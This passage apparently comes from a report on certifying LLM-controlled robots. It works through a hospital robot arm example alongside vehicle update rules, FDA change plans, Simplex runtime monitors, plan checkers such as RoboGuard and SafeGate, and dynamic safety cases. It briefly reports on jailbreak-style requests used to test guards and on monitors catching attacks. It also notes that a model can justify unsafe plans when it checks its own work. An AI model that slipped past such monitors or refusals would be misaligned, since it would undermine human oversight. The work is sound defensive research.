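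Under vehicle rules, authorities approve the carmaker's procedure for handling updates. UN Regulation 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires a carmaker to have a certified software update management system. The certificate lasts at most three years. For every update, the carmaker must check and record whether it affects an approved system, such as the steering or brakes, or adds a function the car did not have when it was approved. The carmaker can release an update to the music player directly, but must go back to the approval authority with one that changes the approved behaviour of the steering.

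The regulation links approved functions to a software identification number, which the carmaker must change when an update requires an extended or new approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the approval. The carmaker must also make sure that a failed update leaves the car in a safe state and that the owner knows what the update changes.

Something similar would be useful for robots whose language model runs on another company's servers. The arm's manufacturer would need a procedure to find out when the supplier changes the model, decide what the change affects and repeat the relevant tests. But Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version. The arm receives no package when it writes a program, so its identification number would be the same before and after the gloves fell.

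### Locked and adaptive algorithms in medicine

The FDA first proposed change plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. At the time, the AI devices it had authorised were mostly "locked", meaning the same input always gave the same result. The question was whether to let "adaptive" algorithms, which change with use, onto the market at all.

In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should put more effort into continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and less into specifying future changes to the algorithm in advance. Even a locked algorithm can become unreliable when it is used with different patients or equipment, and an adaptive one may treat two similar patients differently because they arrived a month apart.

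The FDA nevertheless made the list of changes the centre of its approach. That was probably right for image classifiers, since most manufacturers retrain them in the laboratory a few times a year, and testing before release protects patients better than finding faults afterwards. The 2019 objection is stronger for AI agents, because their behaviour depends more on what people ask them to do, which a list of software changes can't cover in advance.

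More recent proposals go further. Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues argue in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (2025) that medical device rules, made for static products with narrow tasks, do not suit agents that combine tools to carry out a whole clinical workflow. They suggest that regulators could choose not to enforce some requirements in the short term. In the medium term, manufacturers could choose an alternative route that relies less on approval before sale and more on performance in real use, and regulators could return a product that caused problems to the ordinary process. Eventually, they suggest, agents might qualify much as doctors do, gaining independence step by step as they show they can work safely.

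Nobody approves a doctor's future decisions one by one. A medical school examines a sample of a student's knowledge, and senior doctors supervise the first years of work. Approving an AI agent this way would be harder, because a sample of good answers is weaker evidence about a language model than about a person. A doctor who can read three X-rays of a broken wrist can nearly always read a fourth, but a language model may fail on a close variant of a question it has solved. An agent would therefore need a much larger examination, and a new one whenever its supplier replaced the model.

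In January 2026 Utah began a trial of a narrower version of gradual independence, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. It can renew only about 190 common medicines, not including painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention disorders or injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may act alone.

If all 250 renewals in a class are correct, the state can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.2%, which is not especially low for a medicine that could hurt someone. The list of medicines probably does more for safety, because it limits the harm an undetected error can do. Even if the system reasons about a patient in a way nobody has seen before, it can't start the patient on morphine.

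### Limits on actions and results

Utah's list suggests that a change plan could list what an agent is allowed to do and which results are acceptable, instead of listing changes. The approval would then cover any program that stays within those limits, including programs that nobody has written yet. This is a possible reply to the main objection to change plans, which is that an agent's dangerous behaviour may come from something that nobody listed.

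EASA already has terms for part of this. In one of its categories of cooperation between a pilot and an AI system, the "allocation scheme" is the fixed, full set of tasks that either may be given. The "allocation pattern" is who does what at a given moment, which can change during the flight. For example, a system that manages altitude might be allowed to control only the flaps, the thrust and the autopilot setting. It might use all three during the climb and only the thrust in the cruise. The approval covers the full set, so nobody has to approve each new division of the work.

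For the robot arm, the manufacturer has to decide what belongs in the set. Nannini and colleagues think the provider's most basic task under EU law is to make a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. EASA (2026) suggests, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, asking what a system should not be used for. The arm's 20 skills are a poor inventory because a limit that only names the "place" skill would allow the arm to put an object in front of a fire exit, which is dangerous, as well as on a shelf, which is harmless.

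The manufacturer could replace the agent's direct access to the skills with a single larger action, which takes one item from its shelf, carries it in the gripper to a marked place, and puts it down. If there are 30 kinds of supplies, each with its own shelf, and 40 marked places, there are 30 × 40 = 1,200 possible deliveries. If testers repeat each delivery 300 times without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. At one minute per delivery, this takes 6,000 hours of testing, which 20 arms running nonstop could finish in about 12 and a half days.

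The agent can still combine deliveries in any order, so the number of possible programs remains very large. But the arm ends each delivery with an empty gripper and the item in a place that someone has checked, so two deliveries that are safe separately are much less likely to be dangerous together. The limits would also rule out the tray, the missing walking frame and the blocked fire exit, because a walking frame is not on the list of supplies and neither a crate nor a fire exit is a marked place.

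Some combinations would still need attention. The arm could fill a counter until the next box falls off, or deliver 30 individually harmless items to a place where a nurse needs room to work. The manufacturer could limit the number of items in each place, but only if someone foresees the problem. A failure rate just below 1% would also be far too high for glass bottles above head height, so those would need more tests or a lower shelf.

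Limits on results are harder to use before the sale. The manufacturer could promise that the arm drops fewer than one item in 1,000 deliveries, and 3,000 deliveries without a drop would support the claim for that mix of requests. Supporting a limit of one serious injury per million hours in the same way would take millions of hours of testing. Results are also known only after the program has run. They can show that an approval was too generous, whereas limits on actions may prevent the harm if something outside the agent enforces them while it works.

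The narrower arm is also less useful. It needs two trips to carry the two boxes of gloves, and it has to refuse the nurse's request to move the crate away from the fridge unless the crate is on the list and has a marked place to go. A hospital that bought the arm because it could do almost anything may feel cheated. The manufacturer could widen the limits until the staff were satisfied, but the more it allowed, the less it would know about what it was approving.

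A change plan is useful again here, because the manufacturer can use it to list additions to the limits. The manufacturer might plan to add closed packages of up to 2 kilograms, with 300 test deliveries of each new package to each of the 40 places. One arm could finish the tests for a new package in just over eight days. The Machinery Regulation does not prevent a manufacturer from writing such a plan into its risk assessment today, but no standard yet describes what the plan should contain. If the machine is on neither of the Regulation's lists, no outside examiner would have to read the plan.

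## Checking actions while the system runs

A limit on what the hospital arm may do protects people only if something other than the agent enforces it. One proposal is to add a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks the arm's actions during operation and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. An assessor could then examine the fixed monitor instead of the agent's programs, which change from one request to the next. The laser scanner that stops the arm near people is a simple monitor for a single hazard. The question is how many other hazards a monitor could cover.

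### A trusted fallback for an untrusted controller

Control engineers have had a design for this since the 1990s, which they call Simplex. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers certify the fallback and the switching in advance, but not the controller that normally does the work. The design has four parts:

- The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has shown that it is safe. It can be a neural network, a language model or a human pilot.
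- The fallback controller does much less, but engineers can show that it is safe. For the arm, it might brake the wheels and hold the gripper still.
- The monitor tracks the state of the machine and the command that the advanced controller wants to send.
- The switching rule determines which controller's command reaches the motors.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that checking the safety mechanism gets no harder as the advanced controller becomes more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat the check when that controller changes. This design would suit the arm very well, because its new programs, stored notes and model updates all belong to the unverified part. However, Hobbs and colleagues don't see the design as a substitute for some confidence in the advanced controller.

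The switch has to come while the fallback can still prevent the accident. Let A be the set of allowed states, in which the machine is within all its safety limits. Some allowed states are already hopeless. If the arm is 5 centimetres from a shelf at full speed, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. The recoverable set R leaves such states out:

R = {x in A: if the fallback takes over at x, the machine stays in A from then on}

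In each control cycle, the monitor uses a model of the machine, F, to predict the state x′ that the requested command u would produce from the current state x:

x′ = F(x, u)

If x′ is in R, the command goes through; otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately. A machine that starts in R therefore stays there, because every command that goes through leads to a state in R and the fallback keeps the machine in R. The proof holds for any advanced controller, provided that F is accurate and the monitor and fallback work.

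Suppose the arm is moving towards a shelf at 0.8 metres per second and the agent keeps requesting that speed. The arm can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, and its control cycle is 0.1 seconds. It needs 0.8² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 0.128 metres to stop, so at this speed a state is recoverable if the shelf is at least that far away.

| Time | Distance to the shelf | Distance after another cycle at this speed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
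|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.25 m | 0.17 m | 0.128 m | The command goes through |
| 0.1 s | 0.17 m | 0.09 m | 0.128 m | The fallback brakes |

The arm stops about 4 centimetres short of the shelf. If the monitor had only checked whether the next state was allowed, the arm would not have started braking until it was 1 centimetre away, and even with full braking it would have hit the shelf at about 0.77 metres per second.

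A monitor can also work without predicting each command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method that shrinks R by the largest change in state possible in one cycle. The monitor then switches controllers as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set.

If the arm is instead carrying loose boxes of gloves on a crate, the fallback would throw them off, because with a friction coefficient of 0.2 they start to slide when the arm brakes harder than about 2 metres per second squared. Braking at 1.5 would keep them in place, but the arm would need 0.21 metres to stop and would have to start braking one cycle earlier. As with heavy loads, the manufacturer has to make the arm detect the boxes or plan for the worst case. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a recent paper on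 Simplex, stresses that the whole design depends on a switching rule that is safe without reducing performance too much.

It may be impossible to verify one fallback for every crowded storeroom. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that advance verification. Hobbs and colleagues explain that before each step, the monitor checks a complete escape route from the state the step would lead to. If the monitor can't find a safe route, the machine follows the last one that passed. The arm could use this method to plan a way out between trolleys, provided the trolleys don't move in the meantime.

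### Aviation experience

Hobbs and colleagues use a May 2016 F-16 flight to show that a monitor can supervise any kind of controller, including an unconscious human. A student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

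The designers of that system ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. This order made sense because, as one pilot warned, a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out when a takeover stops being a nuisance, researchers had test pilots fly towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a takeover was justified if the pilot had less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid the crash. A robot maker could run similar tests to find out how early nurses want the arm to stop.

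The standards organisation ASTM turned the Simplex approach into a standard, F3269, initially for unmanned aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it was the first standard for this use, and they consider the approach a near-term path to certification. F3269 allows several recovery functions, for example to avoid other aircraft, the ground and no-fly zones. These can conflict, since a turn away from another aircraft may lead into a no-fly zone. Designers can combine the functions into one system that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying all of them, which takes a lot of computation, or rank the dangers and deal with the most serious first. A second edition also makes it possible to use filters that adjust a command instead of switching to another controller.

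*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of such a filter on a modified F-16. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the filter gradually mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's command. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human pilot gave the commands in every flight, so the flights did not test the filter with an AI agent.

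F3269 was written for a problem much like the arm's. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes the design as a way to use complex functions that developers can't get approved to the required level by ordinary means. Instruments can measure an aircraft's altitude and g-force, and engineers have good models of how it responds. Instruments can also measure the arm's speed and its distance from a shelf, but they can't measure whether a patient needs the walking frame that the arm is about to remove.

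### Checking plans and programs

Developers can also check what the agent intends to do before it acts. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of check. A validator accepts or rejects a whole plan or program before use, a filter changes individual actions, and a runtime monitor hands control to a fallback.

A validator needs rules that software can apply. Developers often write them in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. A first attempt at a rule against the tray might be:

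G (driving → no loose boxes on the crate)

G means "at every step", and the arrow means "only if". The checking software converts the rule into a small state machine and runs the plan through it step by step. In the nurse's glove program, however, this rule stops the arm too early. After putting the first box on the crate, the arm drives off to fetch the second while the crate is still standing safely on the floor. The rule should be:

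G (driving while holding the crate → no loose boxes on the crate)

Now the checker accepts the first ten steps and rejects the last, in which the arm drives to the nurse with the crate in its gripper. A manufacturer who foresees that the arm might use a crate as a tray can prevent that use without forbidding all use of crates.

The checker also needs to keep track of what each step changes. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used about 250 lines of ordinary code to build a checker for simulated household robots. It records, for example, what the robot has found and is holding, and rejects an attempt to pick something up when the gripper is full. Checking each plan took 0.008 milliseconds, and the share of steps that succeeded in the simulator rose by up to 11 percentage points. But these rules only test whether the robot can carry out an action. The tray program would pass because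 the arm can lift a crate with boxes on it.

Programs are harder to check than fixed lists of steps. The glove program loops over whatever boxes the cameras find, so the checker can't determine all its steps before the search for boxes starts. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), static analysis, which examines code without running it, can't verify plans that an agent generates in response to its surroundings as it works. Checking every possible course of a plan also becomes impractical, according to the survey, as plans get longer and use more kinds of action. The arm's manufacturer could limit programs to a few simple constructions and check each skill call again just before it runs.

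A third method limits the agent's tools. Qin and colleagues propose a design in which every skill has a description of its permissions, its risk level and the conditions under which it may run. Software outside the agent compares each request with that description. It can also change a request, for example by slowing a grasp when people are nearby. For the hospital arm, this method could enforce a list of approved deliveries, whatever program the agent wrote.

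All these methods require somebody to write the rules. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, criticise rule checkers as "structurally blind" to anything the engineers did not think of. In their system, SafeGate, a language model checks each request by considering the task, the surroundings and the user in turn, looking for four kinds of hazard each time. One kind is harm from the result of an action that seems safe in itself, which would include the missing walking frame.

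Ordinary software then matches each hazard to a template written by people. A template can contain conditions that must always hold, conditions for starting a particular action, and reasons to stop at once. SafeGate accepts the request, rejects it or asks for more information. If the model finds a hazard with no template, the system asks the user to add one and won't proceed until somebody does. Stopping is a sensible response to an unfamiliar danger, but a user such as a nurse in a hurry is poorly placed to write a safety rule. If the model doesn't notice the hazard, the request may go through.

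### Results with robots

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that checks the plans a language model writes for a robot. RoboGuard starts with three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A second language model, which never receives the user's words, applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes specific rules in temporal logic. Ordinary software then checks the plan against the specific rules and replaces the plan if it breaks any of them.

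The researchers used seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each. They tried every wording in three simulated settings, and some tests used requests designed to get around the planning model's own refusals. They also tested a real wheeled robot with five wordings of each behaviour. Qin and colleagues tested their design only in simulation, with a robot arm on a mobile base. Half of their 1,000 trials included an attempt at an unauthorised action, and the other half included a problem during the work, such as excessive force or a person coming close.

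| Test | Unsafe behaviour | Harmless work blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, simulation | Unsafe plans carried out fell from 92.3% to 2.3% | None of 10 safe tasks |
| Ravichandran and colleagues, real robot | Fell from 100% to 0% | None of 10 safe tasks |
| Qin and colleagues, check before starting | 96.2% of unauthorised actions blocked | None of 493 permitted actions |
| Qin and colleagues, monitoring during the work | 61.3% of violations detected | Not reported |

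RoboGuard performed well against deliberate misuse. It let through only 5.2% of attempts, even when the attacker had full access to its internal workings. But the researchers did not test honest requests that lead to an unforeseen accident, like the nurse's. When they made the harmful requests directly, without trying to get around the model's refusals, the planner carried out only 1.3% of them in simulation, even without RoboGuard.

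The evidence on how often the guard blocks safe tasks is weaker. It wrongly blocked none of the ten safe tasks, but the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The safe tasks were also easy to tell from the harmful ones, since they involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. A guard for the hospital arm would have to make finer distinctions, such as between a crate left beside a fire exit and one left in front of it.

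RoboGuard comes with a proof that its final plan always obeys the specific rules. The failures occurred earlier, when the second language model wrote the wrong rules or left one out, for example because it did not recognise that a hammer can also be a weapon. In a separate simulated test, 4.3% of the harmful attempts succeeded. This rose to 12.8% when the second model did not reason step by step, and to 25.7% when randomness was also increased. A proof about the checking software is therefore weak evidence that the robot is safe if a language model has to write the rules.

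The figures from Qin and colleagues need more caution. The 61.3% for monitoring mostly reflects the researchers' own choices, because they set the monitor's chance of detecting a violation at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the environment, which averages 60%. At the highest possible setting, the monitor detected 96.4% of violations, but the paper doesn't report how many false alarms that would cause. It detected only 24.8% of cases where a person came close, because that check was active only in the setting for spaces shared with people. The researchers also accept that they found no wrongly blocked actions partly because the simulation had a clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions.

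Software agents give some idea of what to expect when the boundary is less clear. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which generic monitoring rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Suppose the arm had a monitor with the same error rates, and one in 1,000 of the arm's programs was dangerous. In 10,000 programs, the monitor would catch about seven of the ten dangerous ones and raise about 2,900 false alarms, more than 400 for each dangerous program caught. Rules written for one robot should do much better, but nurses would probably switch off a monitor even if it raised far fewer false alarms than this.

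An agent can also follow every rule and leave much of its work unfinished. In *Soteria* (2026), a software agent with a formally checked planner broke no rules in a test of airline customer service, but completed only 60% of its tasks. This fell to 50.8% when the researchers allowed three attempts at planning instead of eight. Even then, it completed more tasks within the rules than an agent with no guard. A guard may therefore block less useful work than the number of unfinished tasks suggests, since some of the work it blocks should never have gone ahead.

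### Hazards that a monitor misses

According to *Certified Control* (2021), a monitor can be trusted only if it is properly isolated from the rest of the system and its check is sufficient to ensure safety. Isolation is a familiar engineering task, but a sufficient check is much harder to design for a robot arm that accepts any request.

A runtime check works only if someone has specified the hazard and the sensors can detect it. A rule against moving walking frames, for example, fails if the cameras don't recognise a walking frame. Ravichandran and colleagues say their system, RoboGuard, requires an accurate map of the surroundings. In one test, RoboGuard had no rule about approaching a person until the robot had found someone and added them to its map.

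Steps that are safe individually can also be dangerous together. The corrected rule about loose boxes deals with one such combination, because the monitor tracks the crate through the whole program. Other combinations build up over several programs. Suppose a hospital corridor is 2 metres wide, and in the morning the arm leaves a 60-centimetre crate against one wall, with 1.4 metres clear. In the afternoon, it leaves another crate of the same size against the opposite wall for a different nurse. Each program would pass a check that assumed the corridor was otherwise empty, but the remaining 80 centimetres are too narrow for a bed.

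A rule about results would work better here than one about actions. "Always leave 1.2 metres clear" works however many programs, robots or people put things in the corridor, as long as the monitor measures the actual gap before each delivery. This is probably the best way to write rules for an agent, because the manufacturer still has to foresee that the corridor could be blocked, but doesn't have to foresee every way that could happen.

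A second language model that judges each plan with common sense might well notice that loose boxes could fall, even if nobody had written a rule about them. But *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* warns that if the switching decision needs a complex or learned function, assuring the whole arrangement is at least as difficult as assuring the original function. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* adds that a model that generates unsafe plans can also justify them when it reviews its own work.

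The second model could still help, because judging a plan may be easier than writing one, and it can reject doubtful plans. Suppose the arm writes 100 programs a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, or one every ten days. If the second model misses 5% of these, about the share RoboGuard missed in its hardest test, a dangerous program gets through every 200 days. If it overlooks the same dangers as the first model and misses half, one gets through every 20 days. Not every dangerous program injures someone, but both intervals are far shorter than the 114 years between dangerous failures that machine makers expect of a robot's safety functions. A learned checker, like a learned camera system, should therefore add precautions, not replace the laser scanner.

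### What an assessor would have to examine

An assessor who examined the checker instead of the agent would have a shorter job, but not a small one.

| What to examine | Question for the hospital arm |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Does every command to the motors pass through the checker, including commands from saved programs and remote control? |
| Rules | Which hazards do they cover, who chose them, and what did the manufacturer leave to the agent's judgement? |
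| Information | How often does the checker's map miss a person, a walking frame or a loose box, and how old can the map be? |
| Switching | Does the fallback have enough time and space in the worst case, including slow sensors and a heavy load? |
| Fallback | Is stopping safe when the arm is holding a crate above someone or standing in a fire exit? |
| Independence | Can one fault disable the checker and the fallback, or mislead both the checker and the agent? |
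| False alarms | How much harmless work does the checker block, and who can switch it off? |
| Later changes | Who can alter the rules, and which tests does the manufacturer repeat afterwards? |

Coverage is one of the easier things to establish. Qin and colleagues, for example, gave their system a single route to the motors and then audited 240,000 logged decisions to confirm that nothing had bypassed it. The logs can also serve as evidence after the sale.

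Establishing that the checker is independent of the agent takes more work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle, so a fault in a shared operating system can break this guarantee. An assessor would also have to look for less obvious connections, such as a single camera model that supplies the map for both the checker and the agent. The manufacturer must also decide what happens when the checker fails. The design by Qin and colleagues stops all actions by default, which is usually sensible for a robot arm but may leave the arm blocking someone's path.

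Unlike the planner, the checker is there to prevent harm, so it performs a safety function and has to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A manufacturer can meet them with a short program that measures the gap in a corridor. If the manufacturer uses a language model as the checker instead, the safety function again contains learned software, and a notified body may have to examine it.

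## Keeping the safety case up to date in service

An assessor who approves the hospital arm and its runtime monitor has to make assumptions about the hospital, such as what staff will ask for and who will be in the store. These may be true at delivery but false a year later. Another proposal is therefore to write down the whole argument for the arm's safety, including its assumptions, and to keep checking that argument for as long as the arm is in use.

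A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The technical file for a table saw contains similar evidence but largely leaves the reader to work out why it is sufficient. Rushby (2008) makes this complaint about the traditional aviation software standard in *Runtime Certification?*. The standard requires a particular kind of test but doesn't make it immediately clear whether the results should show that the testing was adequate, that the requirements were good or that the software does nothing unintended. According to Rushby, arguing explicitly from safety goals began in Britain after inquiries into several petrochemical disasters.

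### A safety case for falling loads

A complete safety case for the arm would be long, but the part about falling loads could look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Falling loads injure someone less than once in 100,000 hours of operation |
| Argument | An injury requires a delivery, a drop, a person in the way and an impact that hurts, so the injury rate is the delivery rate multiplied by three probabilities |
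| Evidence | 3,000 test deliveries without a drop, which supports a rate below one in 1,000; recordings of the store, with someone in the way 2% of the time; impact tests, in which 5% of falling packages would have hurt someone |
| Assumptions | At most eight deliveries an hour; every load is a closed package held in the gripper; only staff enter the store; the arm runs the model that was tested |

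The injury rate per hour is then at most about

8 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.000008

or one injury in 125,000 hours, which satisfies the claim.

Suppose that after four months the arm starts carrying loose piles in a tenth of its deliveries. Nobody has been hurt, but the log shows that the assumption about closed packages has failed. The 3,000 test deliveries no longer support the claim, because none of them involved a pile, and the manufacturer doesn't yet know whether the arm has become more dangerous.

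The manufacturer could forbid piles for the time being and test them in its laboratory. If a pile falls in one delivery out of 20, the average drop rate with piles allowed is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

and the arm would injure someone about every 21,000 hours. The claim would be false, so the manufacturer would have to keep the ban or find a safer way to carry piles.

This approach has an advantage over a list of hazards because the manufacturer only has to describe what it tested to write an assumption like "every load is a closed package". It doesn't have to imagine the tray, the walking frame or anything else the arm might carry, since all of them break the same assumption. But the log has to record what the arm carries, and the safety case has to cover the right kind of harm. For example, the assumptions in the table don't rule out leaving a closed package in front of a fire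 exit.

### From runtime certification to dynamic safety cases

Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, had already called traditional certification hugely expensive and a barrier to innovation. The 2008 paper turned to adaptive software, which can change or create functions while it runs, for example to keep a badly damaged aircraft under control. Rushby proposed writing the safety argument as a theorem:

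A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

In the safety case, the claim is that if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the design S meets the requirement R. Software can check some of these assumptions during operation. Rushby called this "runtime certification", a name he admitted was provocative, and wanted it to supplement assessment before use.

A failed assumption doesn't always require action, because the current task may not depend on it. Rushby's suggested responses range from making a log entry to starting a recovery, and the wrong recovery can do more harm than the fault. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to regain control when their displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but the software treated that rate as implausible and triggered a reset.

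Some assumptions can't be checked directly. In 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth made a series of violent movements because its software assumed that at most one accelerometer was faulty, when two were. Rushby also suggests comparing a system's behaviour in service with its behaviour in tests. A difference may reveal an error or just a situation that the testers missed. For an AI agent that constantly composes new programs, an exact comparison would keep raising alarms, so the manufacturer would have to compare broader features of its behaviour, such as loads, speeds and destinations.

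Rushby also recommends monitoring what matters for the safety of the whole system, since a component can follow its own specification while the system fails. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. A computer had given the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A simple check that the pumps ran at least once an hour could have revealed the problem.

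In the early 2010s, Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE developed conditional safety certificates for machines that connect to each other in the field, such as a tractor and an implement from different manufacturers. Engineers prepare several safety guarantees in advance, each with conditions that software checks during operation. The arm's certificate might allow 1 metre per second with a closed package and 0.3 metres per second with an unknown load. One machine's guarantee can be a condition in another's certificate. For example, the arm might be allowed through an automatic door only if the door guarantees not to close on it. The software can decide quickly because people have already done the difficult analysis. In a situation that nobody prepared for, the arm has to use its most cautious mode.

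An ordinary safety case can become obsolete while the system is in use, and people have to reassess it by hand (*I came, I saw, I certified*, 2024). Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety cases" in 2015 (*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, 2024). In a dynamic safety case, data from operation can change the argument itself. In the *ACCESS* method (2024), engineers choose which parts of the case to connect to live data, and software keeps re-evaluating those parts. The evaluation reports whether the case is still valid but must not take control of the system. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses measurements from operation to revise the risk assessment for an aircraft that taxis by itself.

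*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes one approach that starts with estimated probabilities and updates them with counts from operation. In a very simple version, the arm's manufacturer would add the new counts to the old ones. Suppose it recorded three drops in 6,000 deliveries before the sale, and the arm then drops eight loads in its first 2,000 deliveries at the hospital. The combined rate is 11 in 8,000, or about 0.14%, which is above the limit of 0.1%.

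If the manufacturer had instead recorded 30 drops in 60,000 deliveries, the combined rate would be 38 in 62,000, or 0.06%, and the safety case would still look sound. Giving so much weight to the old data makes sense if the arm still behaves as it did in the tests. If its behaviour has drifted, the old data no longer describe it, and including them delays the warning. The manufacturer therefore needs a way to detect drift before it can decide how far to trust the update.

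### ARC-2 and the approved baseline

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, connect such measurements to what a robot is allowed to do. They published the proposal in November and work for Wybe Labs, a company that develops governance tools for autonomous systems. A robot first has its model checked and its abilities tested, and then receives an authorisation for particular tasks and places. Its approved condition at that point is the baseline B, a region that allows for normal variation. The distance from the baseline at time t is

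Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

where S(t) is the robot's current state. The distance is zero inside the region. If it grows beyond an agreed margin, a response fixed in advance follows. Eide and Holt accept that nobody can calculate this distance as a single number, so in practice the manufacturer would watch a set of indicators in four areas.

| Area | Possible indicators for the hospital arm | Response to a large change |
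|---|---|---|
| Model | Model version; answers to a fixed set of requests | Restrict, retest, suspend or revoke |
| Abilities | How often it overlooks a person or has to be corrected | Restrict, retest, suspend or revoke |
| Operation | Drops, near misses and the share of loose loads | Restrict, retest, suspend or revoke |
| Environment | New packaging, more people in the store, different lighting | Certify again or revise the permitted conditions |

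A change in the environment gets a different response because it may invalidate the baseline. This is sensible in principle, but the cause of a change in the arm's behaviour may be unclear. The arm may carry more loose piles because its stored notes favour them or because staff ask for more things at once. If the manufacturer attributes the change to the environment, ARC-2 calls for a review but does not restrict the arm, which could keep dropping piles until the review is finished.

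ARC-2 judges a robot's abilities by its worst confirmed result. Eide and Holt point out that a robot with an average score of 0.85 that once fell to 0.20 poses a different risk from one that always scores 0.60. But if every low reading counted, the robot's permissions could only shrink. If a robot is measured once a minute and each reading has a one-in-10,000 chance of being falsely low, the chance of at least one false low reading in 30 days is about 99%. ARC-2 therefore sets a single low reading aside until another confirms it or someone establishes that the measurement was sound. After recertification, the worst-case record starts again, but the new tests must include any confirmed failure that led to the recertification.

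There are four kinds of trigger:

- A collision, excessive force or sudden departure from the permitted area starts a safe transition immediately.
- An extreme failure of one ability, such as recognising people, narrows the robot's permissions and requires a retest.
- A large, fast deterioration across connected subsystems leads to narrower permissions and a retest, then suspension if it continues, and finally revocation.
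- A poor overall risk score leads to cheap precautions first, such as closer monitoring or more human oversight.

Withdrawing permission doesn't require cutting the robot's power. If a robot is lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair, an abrupt stop could injure the patient. Under ARC-2, the robot slows down, brings the patient to a safe position and calls for a qualified person to take over. If nobody comes in time, it makes a controlled stop. Eide and Holt leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws permission is itself a safety function that needs a performance level, like the arm's scanner and brakes.

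A suspended robot can regain its permissions by working while people confirm each important action, then completing a supervised trial and passing an audit. If its authorisation was revoked, it also needs full recertification. Permissions can be restricted automatically, but people have to approve any expansion. Eide and Holt include a way to regain permissions because operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems.

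Nobody has tested this proposal. Eide and Holt provide no results from real or simulated robots, no false-alarm rates and no calibrated thresholds, and they call the missing validation the most important gap. The proposal also suits gradual change better than runtime composition. An arm that uses a crate as a tray on its first day has no earlier behaviour to drift from, so ARC-2 would detect this use only if the baseline described the permitted loads narrowly enough and the arm measured its loads.

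### Snapshots of tools, memory and rules

Nannini and colleagues recommend two practices that a manufacturer could start more easily. The manufacturer would keep versioned snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, and set drift thresholds that trigger a reassessment. Each night, the hospital arm could save its skills and their settings, its notes and stored programs, the standing instructions to its model, the runtime monitor's rules and the model version. If gloves fall on Thursday, an investigator could load Wednesday's snapshot into a test arm and repeat the request.

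The manufacturer could also use a simulator to give the same 500 requests to the approved snapshot and the latest one, then compare the resulting programs. This would show the combined effect of many small notes. Measures of tool use like Rath's could provide the thresholds, once someone has calibrated them on real robots.

Snapshots suit AI agents because much of what changes is ordinary text, which takes little space to store and is readable by an assessor. But if another company hosts the model, the arm's manufacturer can record only a version name, and the supplier may later withdraw that version. Standards may not supply the missing detail soon. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft risk-management standard for the AI Act requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is during operation. They also cite The Future Society's conclusion that the standards "will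 likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

### The new rules for automated driving

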